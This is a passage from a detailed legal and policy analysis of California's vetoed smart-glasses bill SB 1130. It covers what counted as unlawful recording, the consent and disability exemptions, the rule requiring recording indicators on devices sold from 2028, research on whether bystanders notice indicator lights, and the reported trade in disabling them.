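An Apple Watch, for example, can save voice memos and take calls, so it would have needed a recording indicator. A symbol on its screen might not have been enough, because the screen faces the wearer and is often covered by a sleeve. A chime or a bright light would have been safer. Camera glasses were in a better position because their manufacturers had largely added recording lights voluntarily, as CEI acknowledged.

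The manufacturer would also have had to decide when the signal should turn on. The bill defined capture as collecting the sound of another person, so a wearer's own voice did not count. But the manufacturer could not know in advance whether someone else would speak in the background of a call or voice memo, so the cautious design would have been to signal on every call and memo. Other uses of the microphone would not have needed a signal, because the bill excluded temporary processing of sound that nobody stores or sends to another person. Examples include an app that measures how loud a room is and keeps only the decibel reading, and a spoken request to an assistant, provided that the company does not keep the audio.

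The rule was meant to warn strangers about hidden cameras, but it would probably also have made a person's watch chime or light up when she took a call alone in her kitchen. A software update might have been enough to add the signal, since most smartwatches have a screen and many have a speaker. Some bystanders would have welcomed it. Still, nearly all of the inconvenience would have fallen on people who were not secretly recording anyone, and they would have faced it on every call.

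Manufacturers and shops had more to lose. A knowing violation carried a civil penalty of up to $2,500, and the bill did not specify whether each watch sold was a separate violation. If it was, a retailer that knowingly sold 1,000 watches without an adequate indicator could have owed up to $2.5 million. The rule also covered holding devices for sale and made no exception for stock manufactured before 2028. A shop that still had older watches for sale on January 1, 2028 would have had to update them, ship them out of the state or argue that their existing indicators were adequate.

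The exclusions also worked badly at the point of sale, because two of them depended on who was using the device. Read literally, the bill excluded a headset only once an employee was wearing it and an employer had provided it, but the manufacturer had to decide on an indicator long before that. It could sell the same headset to both a restaurant chain and a consumer electronics store. Makers of body cameras that sell to both police departments and private security firms had the same difficulty.

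Hearing aids are an even better example of an unintended consequence. The exemptions for hearing aids and assistive technology applied to "this section", meaning section 632.8, which banned certain recording and the disabling of indicators. The sales rule was in the Business and Professions Code and used the same definitions of a wearable recording device and of capture, but not the exemptions. A hearing aid that only amplifies sound for its wearer would not have met the definition, but one that sends the wearer's voice to a phone for calls would have, and from 2028 it would have needed a signal that people nearby could notice.

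Probably nobody wanted that result, and a court might have avoided it, perhaps by treating the hearing aid as an earphone. But a manufacturer planning its 2028 models could not have relied on that. Press accounts of the veto do not report that Newsom raised this point. The hearing aid example supports his complaint better than the smartwatch does, because the legislature plainly meant to protect people who use hearing aids but failed to do so in this part of the bill.

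### Whether excluding watches would have left a gap

Supporters can fairly reply to the smartwatch objection that a watch can record people secretly too. Patients may be even less likely to suspect a watch than a pair of glasses. In her statement to the committees, Reyes said that wearable devices often look like "ordinary eyewear or fashion accessories", a description that fits a watch. Excluding watches by name would also have encouraged manufacturers to put cameras in them. On this view, the definition was deliberately broad, and the requirements of a private area and a lack of consent were meant to exclude harmless uses.

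This reply is convincing for the recording ban. A patient whose conversation ends up online is no better off if it was recorded with a watch, and most of the protection for ordinary watch owners came from the ban's other conditions.

That argument is much less convincing for the sales rule, which had no such conditions. The incidents in the committee papers involved smart glasses, and the worst of them involved video, which most smartwatches cannot record. A rule that changes how every smartwatch works needs more evidence than the possibility of misuse. The legislature had also already accepted a larger gap, because Reyes had narrowed the definition in a way that left out phones. Far more people carry a phone than wear a smartwatch, and a phone can record sound from a pocket just as secretly.

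## Which recordings the bill would have made a crime

Wearing a covered device, even into a changing room, would not have been a crime under SB 1130. The crime was recording, and a prosecutor would have had to prove all of the following:

1. The defendant operated a wearable recording device
2. to capture sound or video of another person
3. in an area within a place of business
4. where that other person had a reasonable expectation of privacy
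5. without that person's explicit consent.

The enrolled text on GovBuddy defines "capture" and "place of business" but not "operate", "explicit consent" or "reasonable expectation of privacy". The bill would clearly have covered someone who films a stranger undressing at a gym, but probably not most of the filming on streets and in restaurants that supporters cited when they asked for it.

### What counted as capturing someone

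The bill defined "capture" as "to collect and store sound or video of another person" or to collect it and transmit it to "any other person". A livestream from a locker room therefore counted even if nobody saved it. The definition excluded temporary processing of sound or video that nobody stores or sends to another person. The Assembly privacy committee's July analysis lists the bill's definitions and has none for capture, so this one almost certainly dates from the August amendments.

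The exclusion matters most for AI assistants. Suppose a man in a gym locker room asks his glasses to read the label on a shampoo bottle while someone is changing in the background. If the glasses analyze a few seconds of video on the device and then discard it, he has captured nothing under the bill. If they send the video to a company's servers, whether he has captured anything depends on whether the company counts as "another person".

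The association TechNet told legislators that the Penal Code defines "person" to include business entities, because it feared that manufacturers could face prosecution. It inadvertently gave prosecutors an argument against wearers instead. If a company is a person, a wearer who sends it a video of someone changing has sent the video to another person and broken the law.

Other parts of the text suggest that an automatic upload was not enough by itself. The definition of a device covers products that send sound or video "to another device or to the internet", so the drafters could have mentioned transmission to a machine here but did not. The clause on manufacturers refers to services that process recordings "captured by the device", as if the capture were complete before the company received anything. This is probably the better reading, especially since courts tend to resolve real doubts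 about a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

Arguing that a company's storage did not count would have been harder. The definition did not specify who had to store the recording, and it almost certainly covered cloud storage, where many people keep their videos. So if the company kept the locker-room video to improve its software, the man might have captured a recording by asking about shampoo. He could reply that he was operating the glasses to read a label, not to capture anyone. But he would have needed that defense because of the company's decision to keep the video, which he may have known nothing about.

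The definition also left out some things that most people would call recording. Workplace Privacy Report warned that AI glasses can transcribe conversations all day and create permanent, searchable records of them, but the bill covered only sound and video, not text. The definition would therefore not have covered glasses that transcribed a patient's words and immediately deleted the audio, or software that matched a live face to a name and saved only the name.

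The bill may also have failed to cover still photos. Its definition of capture mentions only sound and video, while the clause on filming officials refers to someone who "takes a photograph or makes an audio or video recording". A court could have inferred from the difference that capture did not include photographs. Probably nobody intended this, since smart glasses take photos too and a photo of someone undressing can do as much harm as a clip.

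The bill also would not have stopped anyone from recording a driver's license on a desk or payment details on a monitor, because neither is video of another person. New Car Dealers of San Diego's *What California Businesses Should Know About SB 1130* (2026), an article in a trade association's magazine, points out that glasses can pick up both.

### Which places counted

The bill defined a place of business as a "physical office or retail establishment" where "members of the public receive goods or services" from the business. Shops, salons, gyms and doctors' offices easily fit this definition, and all sides assumed that restaurants did too. The ban applied to "any area within" such a place, so it could also protect staff in rooms that customers never enter, such as a shop's break room.

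The bill would not have covered recordings made in the break room of a warehouse with no customers, in a private home or, most likely, in the locker room of a public school, which is not a business in the ordinary sense. Hospitals are harder to classify. Catherine Crump, a Berkeley law professor who testified for the bill on March 24, mentioned hospital restrooms as places where people already hide cameras, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing. A hospital is not much like a retail establishment or an office, though a court might have stretched the definition to include it.

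Workplace Privacy Report suggested that the bill may have focused on businesses because privacy in public places depends heavily on context. That could explain why Reyes left out sidewalks and parks, but not why a warehouse worker changing into a uniform should have had less protection than a shop assistant doing the same.

### What a reasonable expectation of privacy is

CCIA complained that the bill's privacy standard was ambiguous and could lead to inconsistent enforcement against lawful conduct. The standard's wording was not new, though, and staff of the Senate Public Safety Committee explained it by quoting *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*, a 1994 case in which the Supreme Court of California considered a challenge to drug tests for college athletes. During these tests, an official of the same sex stood five to seven feet away and watched the athlete urinate.

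*Hill* defined a reasonable expectation of privacy as "an objective entitlement founded on broadly based and widely accepted community norms", so a person's own feeling of privacy isn't enough. The court listed several factors that can affect the expectation, including advance notice, the customs and physical setting of an activity, and whether the person had a chance to consent voluntarily.

The court accepted that people expect less privacy in a locker room. But it distinguished between someone who is merely present and someone who deliberately watches another person urinate, and it held that the athletes had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The distinction also fits smart glasses, because people who undress at a gym accept that others will be in the room, but that doesn't mean they accept being filmed.

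The athletes still lost. Under *Hill*, a person who sues over the constitutional right to privacy must also show a legally protected privacy interest and a serious invasion of it, and the defendant can justify the invasion with a good enough reason. The NCAA had evidence that athletes had tried to tamper with samples, and the athletes failed to prove that a less intrusive method would work.

SB 1130 used the expectation of privacy but did not require a serious invasion or let the person recording justify it. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), two employees sued over video surveillance equipment in their office. The Supreme Court of California ruled against them because the actual surveillance was very limited and the employer had strong reasons for it. Under SB 1130, someone who briefly recorded a private area with smart glasses for a good reason could not have relied on the brevity or the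 reason unless a specific exemption applied. A prosecutor would have had fewer things to prove than a person suing, but would have had to meet the higher standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

A person can also reasonably expect some privacy even when others are in the room. New Car Dealers of San Diego cites *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), in which a reporter took a job at a company and wore a camera hidden in her hat. The state supreme court held that employees in a workplace closed to the public can reasonably expect that nobody will secretly videotape them, even if coworkers can overhear them.

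### From the changing room to the sidewalk

A changing room is the easiest case. Its doors and curtains are there to stop people from looking in, and nearly everyone agrees that filming there is wrong. A shopper who records only herself in a cubicle mirror has not recorded anyone else. If she makes the same video in an open locker room while someone changes in the background, she needs that person's consent.

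Someone lifting weights on the main floor of a gym probably has no reasonable expectation of going unrecorded, because members exercise in full view of each other and often in front of mirrors. A gym's ban on filming makes this less certain, since courts consider customs and practices under *Hill* and a member could say she relied on the ban. But one gym's policy is not a widely accepted community norm, and a judge might not want gym owners to decide what counts as a crime.

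A customer who films his food in a restaurant dining room, with the room behind it, would almost certainly not have broken this law. The room is open to anyone who wants a meal, and diners and waiters can see each other. *Sanders* would help staff in a closed kitchen or a manager's office, but it does not help the waiters much, because their workplace is open to the public.

TechNet's letter to the legislature gave two cases of its own. In one, a patient in a doctor's waiting room records a card game with a relative, and another patient is visible in the background. The waiting room is clearly in a place of business, but everyone there can see the second patient, so silent video of her probably would not have been a crime. That answer is harder to accept at an addiction clinic, where being in the waiting room reveals something about a person's health. TechNet also asked whether the same recording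 would be treated differently in a hallway near the treatment rooms. It might well be, since fewer people have a reason to be there and they may overhear medical conversations. TechNet had a point, because the card player could not have been sure where recording became a crime.

TechNet's other case is much weaker, because the recording probably would not have been a crime under the bill. In it, a fitness studio weighs its members on the sidewalk outside the entrance, and a passerby recording his commute for a video diary happens to film one of them. The bill applied only to areas "within" an establishment, and the sidewalk is outside. TechNet suggested that the studio might own the sidewalk, which could make it part of the place of business. Even if a court accepted that, someone who steps onto a scale in front of pedestrians cannot reasonably expect them not to see her.

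TechNet overstated the difference when it said existing criminal laws were much more specific than SB 1130. The state's "peeping-tom" law lists bedrooms, bathrooms, fitting rooms and tanning booths, but also covers any other area where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. It is narrower than SB 1130 mainly because of its other conditions, such as an intent to invade someone's privacy. A list of rooms in SB 1130 would have made the obvious cases clearer, but the waiting room would have remained a difficult case unless the list named it.

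### Most of the filming behind the bill would have stayed legal

The ban would not have applied to most of the men who used smart glasses to film women on beaches and in nightlife districts, because they were not in a place of business. A bar is a place of business, but its main room is about as open to view as a restaurant's. When Reyes presented the bill on March 24, she acknowledged that people can usually film in public without breaking the law. In the same speech, she cited women whom strangers had secretly filmed, although her recording ban would have covered few of those cases.

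The labor federation's restaurant examples have the same problem. If the Victorville influencer filmed from a table in the dining room, the waiters and customers in the video probably had no reasonable expectation of privacy under *Hill*. The federation was right that such a video can expose workers to harassment, but the recording ban would not have prevented it.

Recordings in waxing salons fit the ban much better. A technician who recorded a client during a Brazilian wax in California would have met every condition, although nobody has shown that the technician in New York recorded anything. Consumer Reports gave another example from a 2025 404 Media report on influencers who propositioned massage-parlor employees and filmed their reactions. A worker in a closed treatment room has a strong claim to privacy, stronger than that of a receptionist at the front desk, who is in much the same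 position as a waiter.

Some legislators seem to have hoped for more. At the June 23 hearing, Assemblymember Stephanie Nguyen said that when she talks to someone wearing smart glasses, she looks for the light to find out whether they are recording her. The hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Public Safety* (2026), shows that she wanted to know this in advance, wherever the conversation took place. The recording ban would not have assured her of that on a street or in most public parts of a shop, but the rules on indicators were closer to what she wanted.

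The Assembly privacy committee's staff argued that people have privacy interests even in public. They relied on *Privacy in Authoritarian Times* (2025) by Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University. Solove argues that American law too often treats privacy as secrecy, so that anything a person does in front of others loses protection. Yet people spend much of their lives around others and still expect some privacy, because most strangers pay little attention to them. A device that records a passing moment and makes it easy to find again takes away this obscurity, even if the moment was never secret.

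Solove's idea describes the harm to the women in the BBC's report well. Other people on the street could already see them, but the video brought them an audience of strangers and, in one case, callers who had the woman's phone number. Basing a criminal offense on obscurity is much harder, because almost any street video makes someone less obscure, including a tourist's video of a parade or a journalist's footage of a protest. A law based on Solove's idea would need to distinguish those recordings from ones that target a person.

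SB 1130 relied on the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test, which works least well in public places. The committee's argument from Solove therefore supports a broader law more than it supports SB 1130.

### What explicit consent required

Because consent had to be "explicit," staying silent or continuing a conversation after noticing the glasses presumably would not have counted. A clear spoken yes should have been enough, since the bill did not require written consent. Each person recorded had to consent for themselves. A salon owner could not have consented for a client, and a trainer filming one client in a locker room would also have needed permission from everyone else the camera picked up.

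A sign announcing that staff may record would not have counted as explicit consent. But under *Hill*, advance notice can reduce a person's expectation of privacy, so a business might have argued that because of its sign, the ban did not cover the room. That argument would be weak for a treatment room where clients undress, particularly if a client had no real chance to refuse, and stronger for a consulting room or a manager's office. The bill did not explain how to reconcile its strict consent rule with a privacy test under which notice can reduce protection.

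The consent rule could also have worked against people with good reasons to record. Suppose a patient uses her glasses to record her doctor's instructions in the examination room so she can remember them. If the doctor also has a reasonable expectation of privacy there, as *Sanders* suggests is possible, the patient would have needed the doctor's explicit consent. A car buyer who wanted proof of what a salesperson promised in the finance office would have been in a similar position. Asking for consent is much harder for a buyer who suspects the salesperson is lying than for a patient with a helpful doctor.

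SB 1130 would have extended an existing exception that lets a participant in a confidential conversation record it to obtain evidence of certain crimes by another participant. These crimes include extortion, kidnapping, bribery, domestic violence and violent felonies. Ordinary consumer fraud is not on the list, so the exception would not have helped the car buyer.

### Whether manufacturers could have faced charges

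Early versions of the bill prohibited a "person" from "operating" a device without specifying that this meant the wearer. TechNet argued in March that this wording could make manufacturers liable for what their customers did. By June it had elaborated that a prosecutor could say the company operates the glasses whenever a customer records with them, because a manufacturer may control how a device works and how it sends or stores recordings.

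This was a strained reading. A carmaker does not operate a car just because its software runs the engine. When Senator Reyes's office announced the bill, it also said that individuals would break the law by recording without consent or disabling the light, while manufacturers and distributors would be responsible for products that disable it. But smart-glasses companies often stay involved after the sale, and Meta's use of customers' footage for training made the worry less far-fetched. Supporters also had little to lose by removing the doubt. At the June hearing, TechNet's Dylan Hoffman said he was optimistic that a narrow clarification would resolve it.

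The enrolled bill contained that clarification. A manufacturer, or a provider of software or a service that handles recordings, would not have been liable under the new section "solely because" it supplied or maintained the product. The word "solely" left room to prosecute a company that did more, such as secretly turning on customers' cameras in changing rooms. The clarification answered TechNet's main objection to the recording offense, although manufacturers would still have had separate duties under the rules on indicators.

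The clause did not mention retailers or employers, whom CCIA had also wanted to protect. A shop that sells a pair of glasses does not operate them in any ordinary sense. An employer is different, because a salon might tell its staff to film clients without asking, and holding the salon responsible would have fit the bill's purpose.

### Why the people in a recording could not sue

Until August, the bill would have let the people in an unlawful recording sue under the California Invasion of Privacy Act. TechNet said this made the uncertainty about manufacturers especially serious. The provision would also have given people a reason to sue over minor recordings, since they could have claimed $5,000 per violation however little harm they had suffered.

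The August amendments removed the right to sue under SB 1130, though someone filmed by a stranger in a locker room could still have tried to sue under older privacy law. Enforcement of the bill would have depended on prosecutors, who have plenty of more serious crimes to deal with. At the March 24 hearing, Senator Dave Cortese said during debate on an unrelated bill that "a lot of DAs won't even go after misdemeanors".

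Removing private lawsuits would have protected people from expensive suits over a vague rule, but it probably would also have kept the rule vague for longer, delaying answers to questions like TechNet's waiting-room case. Judges clarify an open-ended test by deciding disputes, and a ban with few prosecutions gives them little opportunity to do so. The Senate floor analysis cites court data showing that only 7 percent of misdemeanors go to a jury trial.

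### Exemptions for disabled people and for filming officials

The bill had two overlapping exemptions for people with disabilities. The older one covered hearing aids and communication devices that help someone overcome impaired hearing or a communication disorder. Reyes told the June hearing that a hearing-aid association had contacted her and that the bill was never meant to cover such devices. The July analysis lists only the older exemption, so the broader one for assistive technology seems to have been added in August. It applied when a person with a disability, as defined by federal law, used a device to take part in daily life or to meet a need related to the disability.

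The broader exemption would have let a blind man use his glasses to send live video of a locker room to a sighted helper who could direct him to his locker. Without the exemption, this would have been a capture, because he would be sending video of other people to another person. A patient with a memory disorder could also have recorded her doctor's instructions without asking first. The exemption did not protect the people around them, who might be undressed and unaware of the camera. Legislators evidently decided that disabled people's access to a gym or a clinic mattered more than that protection, as long as they were using the device for a need of this kind.

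The clause on officials protected anyone who photographed or recorded a public officer or peace officer, as long as the officer was in a public place or the person recording had a right to be where they were. Recording the officer did not "in and of itself" violate the ban, and it did not give police grounds to detain or arrest anyone. So a customer could have used smart glasses to film police questioning a shop's cashier.

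This protection had limits. A witness could film police arresting a patient in a clinic's treatment area, but the video would also show the patient, who was not an official. The clause also applied only to the recording ban, so someone who disabled the light on their glasses before filming the police would still have committed a misdemeanor, even though the recording itself was lawful.

Besides exempting police body cameras, the bill would have extended an older police exemption to its new offense. That exemption lets officers, and people acting under their direction, record any communication they could lawfully have recorded before 1968. An informant wearing smart glasses for the police could therefore have recorded some conversations without consent. The exemption refers to communications, so it is less clear whether it would have covered silent video of someone in a private room.

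### How the penalties came down

On March 24, Reyes told the Senate Public Safety Committee that she accepted its amendments changing the recording offense from a wobbler, which can be charged as a felony or a misdemeanor, to a misdemeanor only. This ruled out state prison. The enrolled bill set a maximum penalty of a year in county jail, a $1,500 fine per violation, or both.

According to the July analysis, a conviction under SB 1130 would have counted as a prior offense and could have led to a harsher sentence for someone who later broke the state's wiretapping or eavesdropping laws. The enrolled bill also dropped this penalty, as it did not amend the sections that set those sentences. But it allowed prosecutors to use any other law with a greater penalty, so the lower maximum would not have protected someone who had also committed a more serious crime.

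The bill did not define what counted as one violation, so a locker-room video showing five people might have been one violation or five, with a maximum fine of $1,500 or $7,500. A patient whose card-game video picked up someone in a clinic hallway would have committed the same offense as a man who deliberately filmed strangers undressing, with the same maximum fine, if the person in the hallway had a reasonable expectation of privacy. A prosecutor might never have charged the patient, and a judge could have given her a much lighter sentence.

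## Recording indicators and the trade in disabling them

To help people notice when a device was recording them, SB 1130 would have required a recording indicator on wearable recording devices sold from 2028 and banned people from disabling such indicators. But the warning light on Meta's glasses stays off during some uses of the camera and microphones, and there is little evidence that bystanders reliably notice it when it is on.

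### What the light on Meta's glasses shows

Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a white light on the front of the frame, which Meta calls the capture LED. In a July statement on its safeguards, Meta (2026) said that the light blinks briefly for a photo, keeps blinking throughout a video and has no off switch. A separate light inside the frame is for the wearer. Ray-Ban's product FAQ, however, says the outward-facing white light is steady during video, and adds that it also comes on while the glasses are starting up.

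If something blocks the outward-facing light, the camera is supposed to shut off until the glasses detect that the light is clear. Meta introduced this check with Ray-Ban Meta, the successor to its 2021 Ray-Ban Stories.

In its July statement, Meta promises the light only for photos and videos that the wearer is saving to a gallery, as Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* pointed out. When the wearer asks the AI assistant about something in view, such as a parking sign, the camera is on but the light stays off. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) sets out this policy, with an exception for the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, on which the light comes on for every use of the camera because of how the hardware works. The light also comes on for livestreams.

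Meta argues that bystanders care most about images the wearer may keep or share, and that people would stop noticing a light that blinked at every question to the assistant. The second argument is plausible, since people do learn to ignore constant signals. But under this policy, the camera can be on while the light is off. Biometric Update's *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters* reports that Meta says it removes details such as license plates and phone numbers from images used for AI, and can use the data in protected form to improve its products. Meta could therefore process images of a bystander who saw no signal.

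People nearby get even less warning when the glasses pick up sound. According to Ray-Ban's FAQ, the outward light comes on for photos, videos and start-up. During a phone call, only the inward light pulses, so a person whose voice is picked up in the background sees no light.

Other makers use different indicators. Snap's Spectacles have a ring of LEDs that lights up during recording, which is harder to overlook than a single dot. The Magic Leap 2, a bulkier augmented-reality headset, has a small front light that comes on whenever its outward-facing sensors are in use, according to *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues, 2025). To know what an unlit light means, a bystander therefore has to recognize the brand and sometimes the model.

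### Whether bystanders notice the light

Researchers have hardly tested how often people notice the recording light on someone else's glasses. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, a November 2026 survey of the field, says that one study of camera glasses is based on wearers' experiences and their accounts of bystanders, and does not directly measure how often bystanders detect recording.

The best experiment on recording lights tested laptop webcams. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reports on 98 people who came to a laboratory believing the study was about how people perform computer tasks. While they read, wrote, played a game or watched a video, the webcam recorded them for 10 seconds and a blue light came on beside the lens. Both happened again while they filled in a paper questionnaire in front of the laptop.

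When the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened, about 28 percent of participants mentioned the light or the webcam from the computer task, and nobody mentioned either from the paper task. When given a list of possible events, 45 percent picked the light for the computer task and 5 percent for the paper task. Of the 44 people who picked the light for the computer task, 20 did not also say that the webcam had recorded them, and some of those 20 may not have known what the light meant. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added large symbols on the screen, and 93 percent of participants noticed the new indicator during a computer task and 59 percent during other tasks.

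The laptop users mostly missed a working light within arm's reach when their attention was elsewhere. That finding applies to glasses too, but the percentages do not. People look at each other's faces when they talk, and Meta's light blinks, so a waiter taking an order might notice it more often than the laptop users noticed theirs. A stranger several yards away in the sun would probably notice it less often, and a client lying face down on a massage table could not see it.

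*Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (2020) tested whether people notice the camera itself. Participants watched a video from a passerby's point of view that showed either glasses with a built-in camera or a GoPro action camera. Of the 90 people who saw the glasses, 14 agreed that the camera was easy to notice, compared with 78 of the 90 who saw the GoPro. Someone who does not realize that glasses contain a camera has little reason to look for a light on them.

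The evidence on the recording light in Meta's glasses comes mostly from people who wear them. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos by owners of such devices, found that wearers thought the light was hard to notice by day and easier to see at night. Many bystanders did not know what it was for, partly because they associate recording with a blinking red light. One wearer was pleased that his fiancée, who dislikes him photographing her with his phone, did not notice when he used the glasses instead. People who make videos about their gadgets are not typical owners, but they have no obvious reason to understate how visible the light is.

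Making a recording light more visible does not ensure that people know what it means. In *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019), a wearer of Snap's Spectacles reported that most of the people in his clips asked about the ring of LEDs on his glasses. He was already filming them by the time he had to explain what it was.

The largest survey, a Chinese one reported in *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), covered 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers. About 41 percent of the bystanders and 35 percent of the wearers thought the lights were sufficient. Roughly four in ten bystanders said that the lights were too small, and similar shares said that they cannot be seen in bright surroundings, are meaningless to people unfamiliar with them, or can be deliberately blocked.

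The survey measured opinions, not whether anyone noticed a light. The researchers had also shown every participant where the light is and what it means, which real bystanders often do not know. But the possible answers listed weaknesses of the product, which may have made participants more critical of it. More than 80 percent of the participants had a university degree, so the results may not apply to the general public, even in China.

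When asked about additional warnings, 72 percent of bystanders and 59 percent of wearers favored a sound. A sound would also help blind people, for whom a light is useless. Bukhari and colleagues found support for combining signals. Eight researchers in their focus group designed five new indicators, and seven students then rated written descriptions of them. The students gave low ratings to purely visual signals when they imagined themselves as distracted bystanders. Bukhari and colleagues had calculated that they needed 28 participants for reliable statistics, so their results are more useful for design ideas than as evidence about the public.

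### What regulators found

In 2021 Ireland's Data Protection Commission and its Italian counterpart questioned the "very small" light on Meta's original glasses, saying that nobody had shown them comprehensive field testing of it. Meta has since enlarged the light from 0.9 to 2 millimeters, which gives it about five times the area if those figures are diameters. In its July statement, Meta also mentions "significant testing" to make the light visible by day, but gives no results.

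Hamburg's data protection authority ran its own tests. Its commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, told a German broadcaster that the light was too faint for people to see reliably in normal daylight, according to Carey (2026), in *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe*. On September 10, the authority published a 53-page report, based partly on taking the glasses apart. The report found that the warning light is often too dim to notice, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*.

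The Hamburg finding is the strongest evidence against Meta's claim that the light is visible by day, because it comes from a test by an authority that does not sell the glasses. However, the finding does not show how many people would understand what the light means.

Hamburg was also applying a stricter law than SB 1130. According to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026), the authority concluded that the glasses do not give people enough notice for wearers to obtain their informed consent. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, similarly warns in *Smart glasses* that an indicator light alone does not meet the European duty to inform people. A sufficiently prominent light would have satisfied the sales rule in California's bill.

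### The rule for devices sold from 2028

Reyes added the sales rule at the request of the Assembly's privacy committee, although the Senate's privacy committee had said in April that the bill did not regulate product design. The rule apparently entered the bill on June 25, eight days after TechNet and its allies sent their joint letter, which would explain why the letter did not object to it.

The change made sense given the problem Reyes described. In the Assembly committee's July analysis, she argued that indicator lights can be hard to notice and may not give people nearby meaningful warning. If so, a ban on tampering would have protected a warning that often failed anyway. Perversely, a company could also have avoided the problem of tampering by selling glasses with no light.

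The enrolled text required an indicator "sufficiently prominent" that a reasonable person nearby "would be alerted to the capturing activity". The test in the June version was whether such a person "would be aware that the device is recording". By changing "recording" to "capturing", the legislature tied the rule to the bill's definition of capture, which includes livestreams and calls but excludes temporary processing.

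That definition differs from Meta's policy. The table compares them for five uses of the glasses, assuming another person is in view or within earshot.

| Use of the glasses | Does Meta's outward light come on? | Would the bill have counted it as capture? |
|---|---|---|
| Video saved to the gallery | Yes | Yes |
| Livestream | Yes | Yes |
| Photo saved to the gallery | Yes | Unclear, since the bill mentioned only sound and video |
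| Phone call that picks up someone else's voice | No | Yes |
| Question to the AI assistant about something in view | No, except on the 2023 model | Probably not, unless someone stores sound or video from it |

### Whether a small light would have been enough

SB 1130 set no minimum brightness or size for the indicator light and no distance from which it had to be visible. It also didn't direct any agency to write such a standard. Manufacturers would have had to decide for themselves what a reasonable person notices, and might have learned they were wrong only when someone took them to court.

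Meta's light is most likely to work indoors and face to face. A shop assistant serving a customer who wears the glasses is a few feet from a blinking light at eye level. Meta argues that people know such lights from laptops and older video cameras, and a court might have accepted that a reasonable person would understand this one too. But someone who sees a light without knowing what it means has not been "alerted" to a recording, and the people who asked about the light on Snap's glasses did not know what it meant.

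The case for the light is much weaker outdoors. The sales rule was not limited to private areas of businesses, so a court could have asked whether the light worked on a beach at noon. After Hamburg's tests, Meta would have struggled to show that it did. The company could have replied that no light is visible in all conditions and that the law required only a reasonable one. But people normally wear sunglasses on sunny streets and beaches, and Ray-Ban sells these glasses as sunglasses.

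On this evidence, the current light would probably have failed the test in daylight and might have passed or failed indoors. It would have failed during phone calls at any brightness, because it does not come on for them. A manufacturer could have fixed that with a software update, if it was willing to have the light blink throughout every call.

A brighter light might have been enough for video, and Meta had more than a year to design one. A sound would have been harder to miss. The glasses already make a shutter sound that the wearer can hear, but Meta has rejected making it audible at a distance as impractical. Phones and car alarms show that a small speaker can be loud enough, so the real objection is presumably that people don't want glasses that beep. That concern is fair at a concert or in a library, but weaker in a changing room, where other people would want to hear the beep.

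The light may also become a better warning as more people learn about it. Meta asks owners to show others how it works. Wang and colleagues found that people more familiar with smart glasses rated the lights as more adequate, but even current users rated them only around the middle of the scale. Under a test based on what a reasonable person would notice, the same light could have failed in 2028 and passed some years later as more people learned about it.

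The bill would have penalized only knowing violations, so a manufacturer whose light was too weak would not necessarily have paid a penalty. A company that had tested its light and honestly thought it prominent enough could have argued that it had not knowingly broken the law, though published tests like Hamburg's would have made that argument harder. The vague standard therefore posed less risk to careful companies than it appears to, but it was also less useful to bystanders.

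### The trade in disabling the light

In October 2025, 404 Media reported on a $60 modification that disabled the recording light on Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The Senate's privacy committee cited the report the following April and added that a simple online search turned up various products for the same purpose. By July, SAN's *Smart glasses users were secretly recording others* described a "cottage industry" of people who offered to disable the light for a fee.

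In its July statement, Meta announced an update that disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has damaged or destroyed the light. Meta also said that it removes ads for tampering services from its platforms, may ban the accounts behind them, and takes legal action against sellers. The statement said that covering the light disables the camera, but on August 27 Schenck (2026) reported in *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* that this check had a simple gap, which Meta was only then closing.

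By September, Meta had switched off photo and video functions on thousands of glasses, according to Biometric Update. Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables business, said that people had tampered with fewer than one in a thousand of the glasses sold. One in a thousand of the 7 million pairs sold in 2025 would be 7,000. The true number may be higher, because Meta can count only the tampering it detects. Himel called the effort to stop tampering a "cat and mouse game".

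Even if only a tiny share of owners have the light disabled, that group may include many of the people who want to film strangers secretly, since most other owners have no reason to pay for the change. One such person can film hundreds of people. But if bystanders overlook the light as often as the research suggests, many people can film strangers covertly without disabling it.

Unlike a state criminal law, Meta's safeguards work in every state and stop the camera before anyone has to find and charge the wearer. But they can also disable the camera for honest owners who permanently damage the light by accident, such as by dropping the glasses. Other manufacturers do not have to adopt similar safeguards, and SB 1130 would not have changed that, since it required a prominent indicator but not a tamper-resistant one.

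### What the bill banned

The enrolled text would have banned making, selling, buying or otherwise acquiring technology designed, marketed or likely to be used mainly for disabling an indicator. It would also have banned using any technology, whatever its main purpose, to disable an indicator "permanently or temporarily". A person who knowingly broke any of these rules would have owed a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

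The Penal Code part of the bill would also have made disabling an indicator a misdemeanor, so a wearer could have faced both a civil penalty and a criminal charge for the same act. Oddly, the civil penalty required a knowing violation, while the criminal ban did not mention knowledge. Courts usually read some requirement of intent into a crime like this, but the legislature could easily have written one.

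The bill used the word "disable" and never mentioned covering a light. The Senate committee's staff had treated these as different acts when they wrote of someone who "obscures, disables, or modifies" an indicator. A defendant could have argued that a light under a sticker still works, so he had not disabled it. This argument would probably have failed against the civil ban, because a removable sticker is the most obvious way to disable a light "temporarily". It had a better chance against the criminal ban, which did not include the word "temporarily".

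Another problem is that the criminal ban covered any indicator that shows a device is capturing. Read literally, that included Ray-Ban's inward-facing light, so a wearer who disabled it because it bothered him would have committed a misdemeanor, even though nobody else can see it.

### TechNet's objection to the "primary purpose" test

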